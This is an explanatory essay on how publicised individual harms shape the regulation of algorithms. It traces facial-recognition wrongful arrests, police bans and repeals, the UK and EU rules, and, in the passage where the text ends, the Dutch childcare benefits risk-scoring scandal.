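# How cases of individual wrongful harm drive the regulation of algorithms, and what they leave out

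## Named victims, statistical victims and the making of rules

Legislators, campaigners and journalists credit several rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) to people whose injuries became public. These people include a man police arrested on a false face match, parents a government branded as fraudsters, students a formula marked down, and teenagers who died after talking to chatbots. Other harms have no identifiable victim. Researchers find some only by comparing large sets of records, and others, including the worst that people in the field warn about, have never happened. If rules mostly follow publicly known injuries, lawmakers may be leaving these other harms unregulated.

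The contrast between named and statistical victims predates the algorithms now being regulated. In *The life you save may be your own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to stay alive until Christmas. He expected strangers to send her many small donations. Then he imagined a report that Massachusetts hospitals will decline without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients will die as a result. He thought hardly anyone would cry over that or write a cheque. The essay appeared in *Problems in Public Expenditure Analysis*, a volume on how governments should weigh their spending, and its main subject was the hospital patients. Schelling left the worth of any particular life to moral argument and asked what a lower chance of dying is worth to the people who run the risk.

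*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) illustrates the idea with a city of one million people where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The city can expect to save two lives, but nobody can say which two people would otherwise have died early. Suppose each resident would pay $20 (an invented figure) for the reduction. Together they would pay $20 million to save two lives, so economists would put the "value of a statistical life" at $10 million. Government agencies around the world use such values to judge road safety measures and cuts in air pollution.

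So regulators can take unnamed people into account by calculation. This requires a measured risk, which regulators have for exhaust fumes but mostly lack for new software. They can also be forced to abandon a calculation when the people it covers recognise themselves in it. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a lower value on the lives of elderly citizens, who had fewer years left to lose. Banzhaf recounts how a public outcry, taken up in Congress, forced the agency to back down.

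### Terms

A dispute over a credit report illustrates most of these terms. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. Staff refused him credit and wrongly told him that the government had him on a "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion was selling lenders an add-on that used software to compare customers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, reproduced by the law firm Severson.

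Ramirez is a *named victim*, someone whose identity is public and whom an automated system or its use has harmed. The term is narrower than the psychologists' "identifiable victim". Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, count a victim as identifiable once chance or choice has settled who it is, even if nobody knows anything about that person. A *statistical victim* is someone whom a system harms or will harm according to the figures, but whom nobody can point to, like the two residents of Banzhaf's city.

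An *incident* is an event in which harm has occurred, such as the refusal at the dealership. A *hazard* is an event or condition that could have caused harm, or still could, but has not. A false terrorist alert in a file that no lender has asked to see is a hazard. (Laws that require companies to report incidents have definitions of their own.)

*Diffuse harm* is spread over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot tell that they lost anything. If a faulty pricing formula overcharged a million borrowers by five dollars a year, the overcharges would total five million dollars a year but probably not lead to a single lawsuit. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that a single event or failure kills or injures many people, or does comparable damage. For example, a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, might help someone make and release a deadly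 pathogen.

A newspaper could not name the borrowers or the people the pathogen might kill, but for different reasons. The borrowers have already lost money, though each lost too little to notice. An auditor with access to the records could find the losses, add them up and perhaps find a borrower willing to speak. No audit can identify the victims of a future epidemic, because they haven't died yet. A catastrophe would produce thousands of names, but a rule meant to prevent it has to be made beforehand, using tests, near misses and forecasts. If the rule works, the people it saved will never find out. Better statistics could therefore help a great deal with diffuse harm but much less with catastrophic risk, where lawmakers would still have to argue about the future.

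### From an injury to a rule

An injury can lead to a rule through the courts, the press and organised campaigns, or a legislature's agenda. These routes overlap, since lawsuits get press coverage, which reaches legislators.

Courts wait for somebody to bring a case, and in the US federal courts that person needs *standing*, which means showing an injury of their own. According to *Article III Standing*, a guide from the US privacy group EPIC, the injury must be concrete, particular to the person suing, and either actual or imminent. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the false alerts. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court threw out most of that award by five votes to four. TransUnion had passed the alerts to businesses for 1,853 people, including Ramirez, during the seven months that the lawsuit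 covered, and the majority likened their injury to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not shown them to any lender in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that without concrete harm there was no standing.

Congress had given consumers a right to sue over carelessly kept credit files. The majority held that breaking such a law does not by itself injure anyone. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, objecting that the Court was relieving the legislature of "its power to create and define rights", the Los Angeles Times reported. The same software fault had affected all 8,185 people, but the majority divided them by whether the hazard had become an incident.

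The Court did leave an opening for people merely at risk. They cannot claim damages, but they may ask a court to stop the conduct if the harm is imminent and substantial enough. A disaster that might come in some future year will seldom meet that test. In 2013 the Court had turned away people who expected the government to spy on them, because their fears rested on a chain of events that might never occur. Diffuse harm faces a separate obstacle. According to FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements*, federal courts have traditionally declined to hear "generalized grievances", complaints that a very large part of the public shares, and have left them to the elected branches. These limits apply to lawsuits in federal court. State and foreign courts have their own rules, and a regulator can often act without waiting for an injured person to sue.

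In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference paper, the political scientist Thomas Birkland observes that journalists reliably give prominence to events with vivid images and sympathetic victims. Campaigners then present the event as a failure of policy and propose a remedy, often one they already favoured, arguing that it would have prevented or lessened the injury. When the infant Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well, sympathetic donors sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein say that sum could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care. Psychologists have run experiments to find out how much of this effect comes from identifying the victim alone.

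It is less clear that this sort of public attention reaches lawmakers. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. Public attention to AI led attention in Congress where people were discussing AI's economic side, but had no such influence where they were discussing its ethics. A machine's false accusation seems to be an ethical matter, so this finding casts some doubt on the idea that an outcry over one victim is enough to reach lawmakers.

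John Kingdon's 1984 book, based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy, gives the standard account of how a legislature takes up one problem rather than another. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. The *problem stream* contains the conditions competing for lawmakers' attention. In the *policy stream*, specialists develop proposals, sometimes well before anyone in power wants them. The *politics stream* consists of the partisan make-up of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a proposal can advance. Signé explains that later researchers split the window in two because many problems get onto the agenda and no further. The second, the "decision window", depends heavily on party numbers and on who holds a veto.

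Lawmakers notice problems partly through indicators, such as death rates or unemployment figures, and statistical victims usually appear in this form. Kingdon thought that indicators often need a push, which may come from a *focusing event*, a sudden harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland defined the idea strictly enough to measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version of his definition in which such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects or could affect a definable area or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska fits this definition well. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

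Most events achieve less than that. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter, and research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that a single event seldom opens a window. Windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often change policy. Even a new law after a disaster is weak evidence that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws only add money to existing programmes. In Birkland's summary, events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not create policy by themselves. Indicators can also put a problem on the agenda quickly. When cases of swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 mounted within months, the rising counts had much the same effect on the agenda as a sudden disaster would.

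One person's injury also may not count as a focusing event. A wrongful arrest happens at a definite time and place, but the public may hear of it months later, and a benefits system can produce false debts for years before anyone outside it understands why. Kingdon used the term more loosely than Birkland does, and included symbols that suddenly catch on. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Kingdon argued that symbols catch on when they capture something people already vaguely sense. Birkland separates symbols from events, which seems right here because a named victim can be either. An injury that comes as a shock may put a new problem before lawmakers. One that confirms a widespread suspicion may come to stand for harm spread across many people, and a law that follows could address much more than the victim's own case.

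### Three claims and four questions

*Incident-driven regulation* means rules that a government adopts in response to a harm that has already happened. *Anticipatory regulation* means rules meant to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. A single law can contain both. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models based on their capabilities.

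A common view is that AI regulation follows scandal and so misses problems that have not yet caused one. This view combines three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

1. Named victims caused the rules.
2. The rules cover little beyond the harm in the victim's story.
3. Lawmakers neglect other risks as a result.

Kingdon's account gives some reason to doubt the first claim in its simplest form. If a proposal was already waiting in the policy stream, the victim's case may explain why it passed in a particular year but almost nothing about its content. The second claim is the easiest to check, because the text of a rule shows whom it protects and from what. The third is much harder to check, because it needs a comparison with what lawmakers would have done without the scandal, which nobody can observe. Attention is scarce, so one story may well crowd out another problem,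 but lawmakers also pass over risks because the remedy is expensive, the evidence is thin or an industry objects. A scandal can also leave behind a regulator with staff and legal powers that it later uses on other problems.

Four questions, put to each case, help to test the claims.

A victim's story cannot have caused a rule that existed before the public knew of the victim. If the story became public first, the timing alone doesn't prove that it led to the rule, so it also matters whether the people who wrote the rule drew on the story.

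The same injury can lead to very different rules, such as a ban, a duty to test a system or a duty to tell people about it.

A rule prompted by one person's case may leave out other uses of the same technology, or people whom the same system harmed less visibly. Such a gap does not by itself show neglect, since another law may cover it.

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how "alarmed discovery" of a problem fades once people see what the solutions would cost. A rule that legislators pass during the alarm has to survive after the victim is out of the news, while organisations are still paying to comply.

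## Facial recognition: wrongful arrests and police bans

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019. The first publicly known case of police wrongly arresting an American because of a false match emerged thirteen months later. No named victim's case can therefore have prompted the first bans, although wrongful arrests now feature in most arguments for restricting the technology. The arrests shaped later, narrower rules on what police must do after the software suggests a match.

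### How a search returns lookalikes

Police usually start with a picture of someone they cannot identify, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a numerical code called a template and compares it with templates made from licence photographs or mugshots. Each comparison produces a score, and an analyst or detective receives the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. The score measures only how similar the two templates are. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman suing over his arrest, stress in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the software found the right person.

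Searching a larger database flags more innocent people. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million different people, and each comparison between two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match. One search makes 10 million comparisons, so on average it will flag ten innocent people. If the culprit's photograph is also in the database and the software finds it, the list has about eleven names, and a name picked at random has about a one-in-eleven chance of being the culprit's. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A detective who thinks these two situations are equally likely should give each person on the list about a 5% chance of being the culprit before looking at any other evidence.

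An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one template. But at the same rate, a single search of FACES, a database that police across Florida share, would produce 38 or 39 false matches, because it held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. James Craig, Detroit's police chief in 2020, said from experience that if his officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people 95% to 97% of the time.

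In real searches, poor light, low resolution or a face turned from the camera makes errors more likely. Police can require a higher score before the software reports a match, which removes some lookalikes but also misses more culprits. Some systems return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the matches are. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests in which many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, though the best algorithms showed much smaller gaps.

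Detectives often put the candidate's photograph into a lineup next, along with "fillers", pictures of people who resemble the candidate but are known to be innocent. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who was only guessing would pick an innocent suspect about one time in six, so a pick counts as evidence. But when facial recognition software has chosen the suspect for resembling the culprit, while an officer has chosen the fillers for resembling the suspect, the suspect will tend to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. An honest witness who picks the closest face is then likely to pick the suspect. Because the software match and the witness's pick both rest on the same resemblance, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

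Having an officer compare the two photographs does not solve the problem, because the same resemblance can mislead the officer. Dillon's lawyers cite average error rates of about 30% among professional face examiners on simulated searches.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, which ran a search in March 2019. The New York Times later reported that the software returned 243 photographs in ranked order, and that Robert Williams's expired driving licence was ninth. The person running the search judged it the best match. The report sent back to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

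Detroit officers put the licence photograph in a lineup anyway. They showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been in the store on the day of the theft, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same poor footage and so, like the software, was comparing one picture with another. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the software match and the contractor's identification were.

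Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife, two young daughters and neighbours. They held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell. When they showed him the surveillance stills, he told them, "No, this is not me." Jones's *The Face of Criminality* (2026), a law review note on facial recognition, opens with this exchange. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

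The New York Times and an ACLU complaint to the police made the story public on 24 June 2020. Williams sued in April 2021 and testified to a congressional subcommittee that July. Researchers have since sent his story to legislators to test whether it moved them. Detroit settled on 28 June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and accepting new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years.

Under those rules, which the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* sets out, detectives may hold a lineup after a face match only if they also have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. A match followed by a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document the other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off on it.

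Police may not reuse the photograph the software found when they hold a lineup. Witnesses must see one picture at a time, and nobody may tell them that a computer suggested anyone. Analysts must record the quality of the original image and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up. If a search finds someone's old licence photograph but misses the new one, that is a reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors receive these records whenever charges follow. The department also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant, and to tell prosecutors about any that rested only on a match or on a match and a lineup.

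These terms closely match the errors in Williams's case, so his case shaped the content of the rule as well as its timing. They still allow the police to use the software. The ACLU calls any police use of it "deeply problematic" and presents the agreement as the best set of rules for departments that insist on using it anyway.

An earlier Detroit rule was not prompted by Williams's case. In August 2019, The Washington Times (2019) reported that civil liberties advocates were alarmed by police cameras in the city that could identify people in real time. The next month, Detroit's police commissioners limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The rule would have barred a search for a shoplifting suspect, but the search that found Williams had taken place six months earlier.

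### Bans that came before the victims

San Francisco's supervisors passed their ban by eight votes to one. They warned in the ordinance that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". Continuous monitoring is a diffuse harm that would exist even if the software never made a mistake. The ordinance also required city departments to get approval for other kinds of surveillance equipment. Privacy groups had been promoting this requirement in many cities, so it was already in what Kingdon calls the policy stream.

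Two tests in 2018 provided evidence of errors in face software. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The result showed that face software could fail some groups far more often than others, although guessing sex is a different task from finding a suspect in a database. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. The ACLU's test gave campaigners well-known faces to show the public, although nobody had been arrested because of it.

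Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Northampton, Brookline and Cambridge followed San Francisco in banning facial recognition before Williams's story appeared. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had already arrested Nijeer Parks on a false match in February 2019, and he spent ten days in jail. The councillors could not have known, because the press did not report his case until December 2020.

On 24 June 2020, the day the Williams story appeared, Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban. The councillors had held a hearing earlier that month, so the story cannot have put the matter on their agenda. A day later, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley, with allies in the House, introduced a federal moratorium bill, which would have taken longer than a day to write. Congress has not passed it or its later versions.

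Accounts differ on whether Boston's police had ever used the technology. The commissioner, William Gross, told councillors that the department did not use it and that he considered it unreliable. Campaigners pointed out that a newer version of the department's BriefCam video software had face recognition built in, so an ordinary upgrade could introduce it. The city had also tried an IBM system with a face-capture function on crowds at a music festival in 2013. Police denied having any part in the trial, but journalists who found the project's files said the files showed officers learning to use the system. San Francisco's police said they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, and it is much easier to ban a tool that the police say they are not using.

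George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020 influenced the politics of that June more than Williams's case did. Mass protests made racism in policing a national issue. On 8 June IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and within three days Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on supplying theirs to police. Floyd was not a named victim in the sense used here, since no automated system played a part in his death. But his murder made arguments about racial bias in police software far more urgent before Williams's case was widely known. Judging by dates alone, either case or both could have influenced the bans adopted after 24 June 2020, including the one in Minneapolis in February 2021.

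The table lists the main events and, for each, the number of US wrongful arrests from false matches that the press had reported by then. It uses the dates in Dillon's complaint.

| Date | Event | Wrongful arrests publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans police use | 0 |
| 24 June 2020 | Boston's council votes for a ban; Williams's story appears | 1 |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis bans police use | 3 |
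| July 2022 | Virginia and New Orleans allow police use again | 3 |
| June 2024 | Detroit settles with Williams | 6 |
| June 2026 | Dillon sues in Florida | 15 |

### Repeals and the police case

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically allowed it. The bill's sponsor acted after a newspaper reported that Norfolk detectives had been using it without their chiefs' knowledge. A year later the legislature reversed itself, and a law permitting the technology took effect in July 2022. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Murders had risen sharply in New Orleans and much of the country, and the city's police argued that the ban was depriving them of leads.

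Police have a serious argument for using facial recognition. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, said the city's detectives requested 7,024 face searches in 2018, got possible matches in 1,851 cases and made 998 arrests as a result. That June, police in Maryland used a search to identify an uncooperative gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper. A search can also clear someone. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide, said he had been a passenger in the car and not its driver. His lawyer used Clearview AI's software to find a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger side, and prosecutors dropped the charge. Mistaken identifications by eyewitnesses were also sending innocent people to prison long before police had facial recognition software.

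Comparing the fifteen known mistakes nationwide with New York City's 998 arrests in one year is a limited guide to how common mistakes are. The 998 may include people who were wrongly arrested, and the fifteen are only those who found out what had happened and made it public. Nobody publishes a national total of police face searches, so an error rate can't be calculated.

Virginia's new law does include protections against wrongful arrest. It forbids police to use a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, or to use the technology to track an identified person in public in real time. It also requires software that scored at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. A true positive is a correct match, so the score measures how often the software finds a person whose photograph is in the database. The requirement doesn't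 limit how many innocent people the software also returns. In the example of 10 million photographs, software could score 98% and still return ten lookalikes.

The repeal also shows a weakness in basing a ban on errors. Lawmakers who accept that argument can lift the ban once a vendor's software scores better on tests. Greater accuracy does not address the objection to constant monitoring, since more accurate software makes monitoring easier.

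Other states have mostly chosen limits over bans. Massachusetts, Maine, Montana and Maryland all restrict police searches. In Maine, an officer may request a search only with probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the picture committed a serious crime. Maryland's 2024 law followed news reports about Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland transit police had wrongly arrested in 2022, though this timing does not prove that the reports led to the law. Indiana, like Detroit, prohibits an arrest based only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Dillon's lawyers count at least twenty US jurisdictions that still ban police use altogether.

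### The wrongful arrests since

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed fourteen people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. Most are Black. Lineups that included a face chosen by the software contributed to at least seven of the arrests. By June the list had grown to fifteen with the addition of Jalil Richardson. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, had brought him from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky case is described below, is on neither list and would be the sixteenth. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on "Nick", an innocent man caught up in another Jacksonville investigation, who may be one more.

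These numbers lag well behind the arrests. Police detained Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. Her case also shows how a search can fall outside rules written for police departments. A bank investigator looking for a fraudster in Maryland sent a security image to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the search. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

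On 26 August 2024, two months after the Detroit settlement, a deputy in Fort Myers, Florida, arrested Dillon on a charge of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. In *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), his lawyers say they believe the facial recognition search used photographs an officer had taken of a computer screen playing the surveillance video. According to the complaint, a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office reported "a 93% match on facial features", and the restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was completely sure.

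The investigating officer had good reasons to doubt that Dillon was the suspect. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. A check of licence-plate cameras had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county. Dillon had told the officer by telephone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October.

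Jacksonville Beach police had already been under an order since April 2022 stating that face matches were only leads and that officers must determine identity themselves. The order did not specify what that required, and Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably believe a photo lineup was enough. Detroit's settlement closes that gap by not counting a lineup as an independent determination of identity.

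Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time. Fargo's police chief admitted in March 2026 that his department had made errors, and apologised to the community but not to Lipps. She sued in September, seeking $10 million according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). One of her lawyers told Ratanpal that the suit could "send a message to other departments". By early December Fargo had asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million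 suit* (2026).

A federal court in Kentucky has gone some way towards requiring police to corroborate a face match before making an arrest. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, was looking for a check fraud suspect and allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify Osorio, who went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied Kilmer, at this stage, qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

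The ruling is important but narrow. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove his. One trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts. More importantly, the ruling concerns a match with no supporting evidence. When Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on a false match in 2023, a witness had also picked her photograph from a lineup. Judge Judith Levy called her arrest and jailing troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

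As in Woodruff's case, a lineup appeared to confirm the match for more than half of the fifteen people Dillon's lawyers count. A constitutional rule against relying on a match alone might not have protected them, but the Detroit and Indiana rules would have if officers had obeyed them.

### Searches that defendants never hear about

A person can become a named victim of facial recognition only if they know that police used it. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after face searches and had seldom told them about the searches. Dillon's lawyers say Florida's FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. If defendants, or judges deciding whether to sign a warrant, don't know about a search, they cannot ask how many other people it flagged.

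Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a fifty-dollar crack cocaine deal in 2015, after facial recognition software had given the match a low confidence score. Lynch learned of the search and maintained that the match was wrong, but he could not get enough information about the search before trial to challenge it properly. He is not on the ACLU's list, and without that information he had little chance of proving the error that would have put him on it.

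A detective investigating a murder in Cleveland asked a judge for permission to search an apartment linked to Qeyeon Tolbert, saying that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. The affidavit did not mention that the identification came from a face search, or that the search had produced pictures of several people, according to the defence lawyers' association brief described in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026). Officers found evidence in the apartment, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The ACLU of Ohio says the trial judge excluded the evidence. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* reports that an appeals court then found no violation of Tolbert's rights, though the association was still arguing otherwise in April 2026.

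Tolbert is a much less sympathetic figure than Williams, and campaigners can't present him as obviously innocent. Yet the judges who signed the warrants in both cases lacked the same information. A rule requiring police to disclose every face search would protect people like Williams before anyone knew they were innocent. Detroit's settlement provides some of this disclosure by sending the records to prosecutors, and defence lawyers may be able to get them from the prosecutors.

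### When the match is correct

Facial recognition can also do harm when it is accurate. Ferguson (2021), in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, separates face identification from face surveillance and face tracking. Identification puts a name to a picture of an unknown person, as Detroit police tried to do. Surveillance scans crowds or footage for anyone on a list, and tracking follows a particular person from place to place. More accurate software would have spared Williams, but it would also make surveillance and tracking more powerful. People who stay away from a protest because cameras can identify them are harmed even if the cameras are never wrong, and their cases are unlikely to make the news.

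A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to search for a suspect in a specific violent crime. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had for two years been getting live alerts from a private camera network that scanned faces in the street. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. No well-known false match exposed the practice, and rules about lineups would not have applied to it.

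Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought Britain's leading case, although the software had not misidentified him. He twice came within range of South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras in Cardiff, once while Christmas shopping in 2017 and once at a protest in 2018. Such cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist. Bridges was not on it, and the system was designed to delete the data of people who did not match almost immediately after the comparison. He could bring a claim without showing that the cameras had caused him any loss.

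In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex.

Bridges lost on one point, his argument that the intrusion was out of proportion to its benefits. He said the court should count everyone the force had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people over two years. The judges considered the effect on Bridges himself negligible and held that it did not carry more weight because others had shared it. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote. Economists do multiply in this way when they put a value on cleaner air, as in Banzhaf's example. Under the court's approach, a diffuse harm such as a very slight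 intrusion on a whole city may never outweigh a benefit to the police.

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime among young people, to a man on the force's watchlist. Officers held him for at least twenty minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the force to the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. They argued mainly that the force's policy still let officers put cameras almost anywhere. Thompson's experience gave the case an individual story, but the legal claim concerned everyone who walks past a camera.

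In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The low error rate goes a long way towards answering concerns about mistakes, though the racial imbalance remains. It does not answer the objection that police checked about three million people who were not on any list.

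Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition is growing. The UK government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025, and the next month announced plans to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to fifty. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a trial of phone-based recognition with 100 officers, and Merseyside Police planned to use live facial recognition cameras in Liverpool with Home Office funding, according to reports collected in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest (*A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…*, 2026).

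The EU AI Act restricts police use of face recognition even when the matches are correct. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and police need authorisation from a court or independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The act's preamble mentions both biased errors and the danger that such systems "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling.

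The act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently. It classes the software as high-risk and generally requires police to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which is roughly what Detroit police were attempting with the Shinola still. The act forbids police from making a decision that harms someone based on the software's output alone. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did, or from security cameras. These limits apply however accurate the software is. If police start an urgent live search and are then refused permission, they must stop at once and delete the results, even if they have found the right person.

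## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority accused parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. It wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). The affair brought down the government in January 2021. Politicians in Brussels, where the EU was working on its AI Act, took it as a warning about algorithms. The tax authority had used software that gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. This software helped choose which families to investigate, but the debts that ruined them came from rules that officials applied afterwards.

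### From a risk score to a ruinous debt

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, so parents who have done nothing wrong may still have to return some of the money.

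From 2013 the authority scored applications with software it called the risk classification model. Its developers had compared past applications that were correct with others that were not. The software checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added points for each one that applied, with some factors adding more than others. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The model could also adjust itself over time without a programmer deciding on the change. Such a design can repeat old prejudices. If officials had looked hardest for mistakes in foreigners' applications, the past examples would contain more of those mistakes, and the software would then send more foreigners' applications to officials.

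One factor in the risk model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, because adding points for not having a Dutch passport treats people differently by nationality, even if Belgians and Moroccans get the same number of points. Citing the newspaper Trouw, *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022) also lists low income and dual nationality as major risk indicators, though a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship would not by itself have identified dual nationals. The authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018 and deleted the factor in April 2019, according to a government reply in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications.

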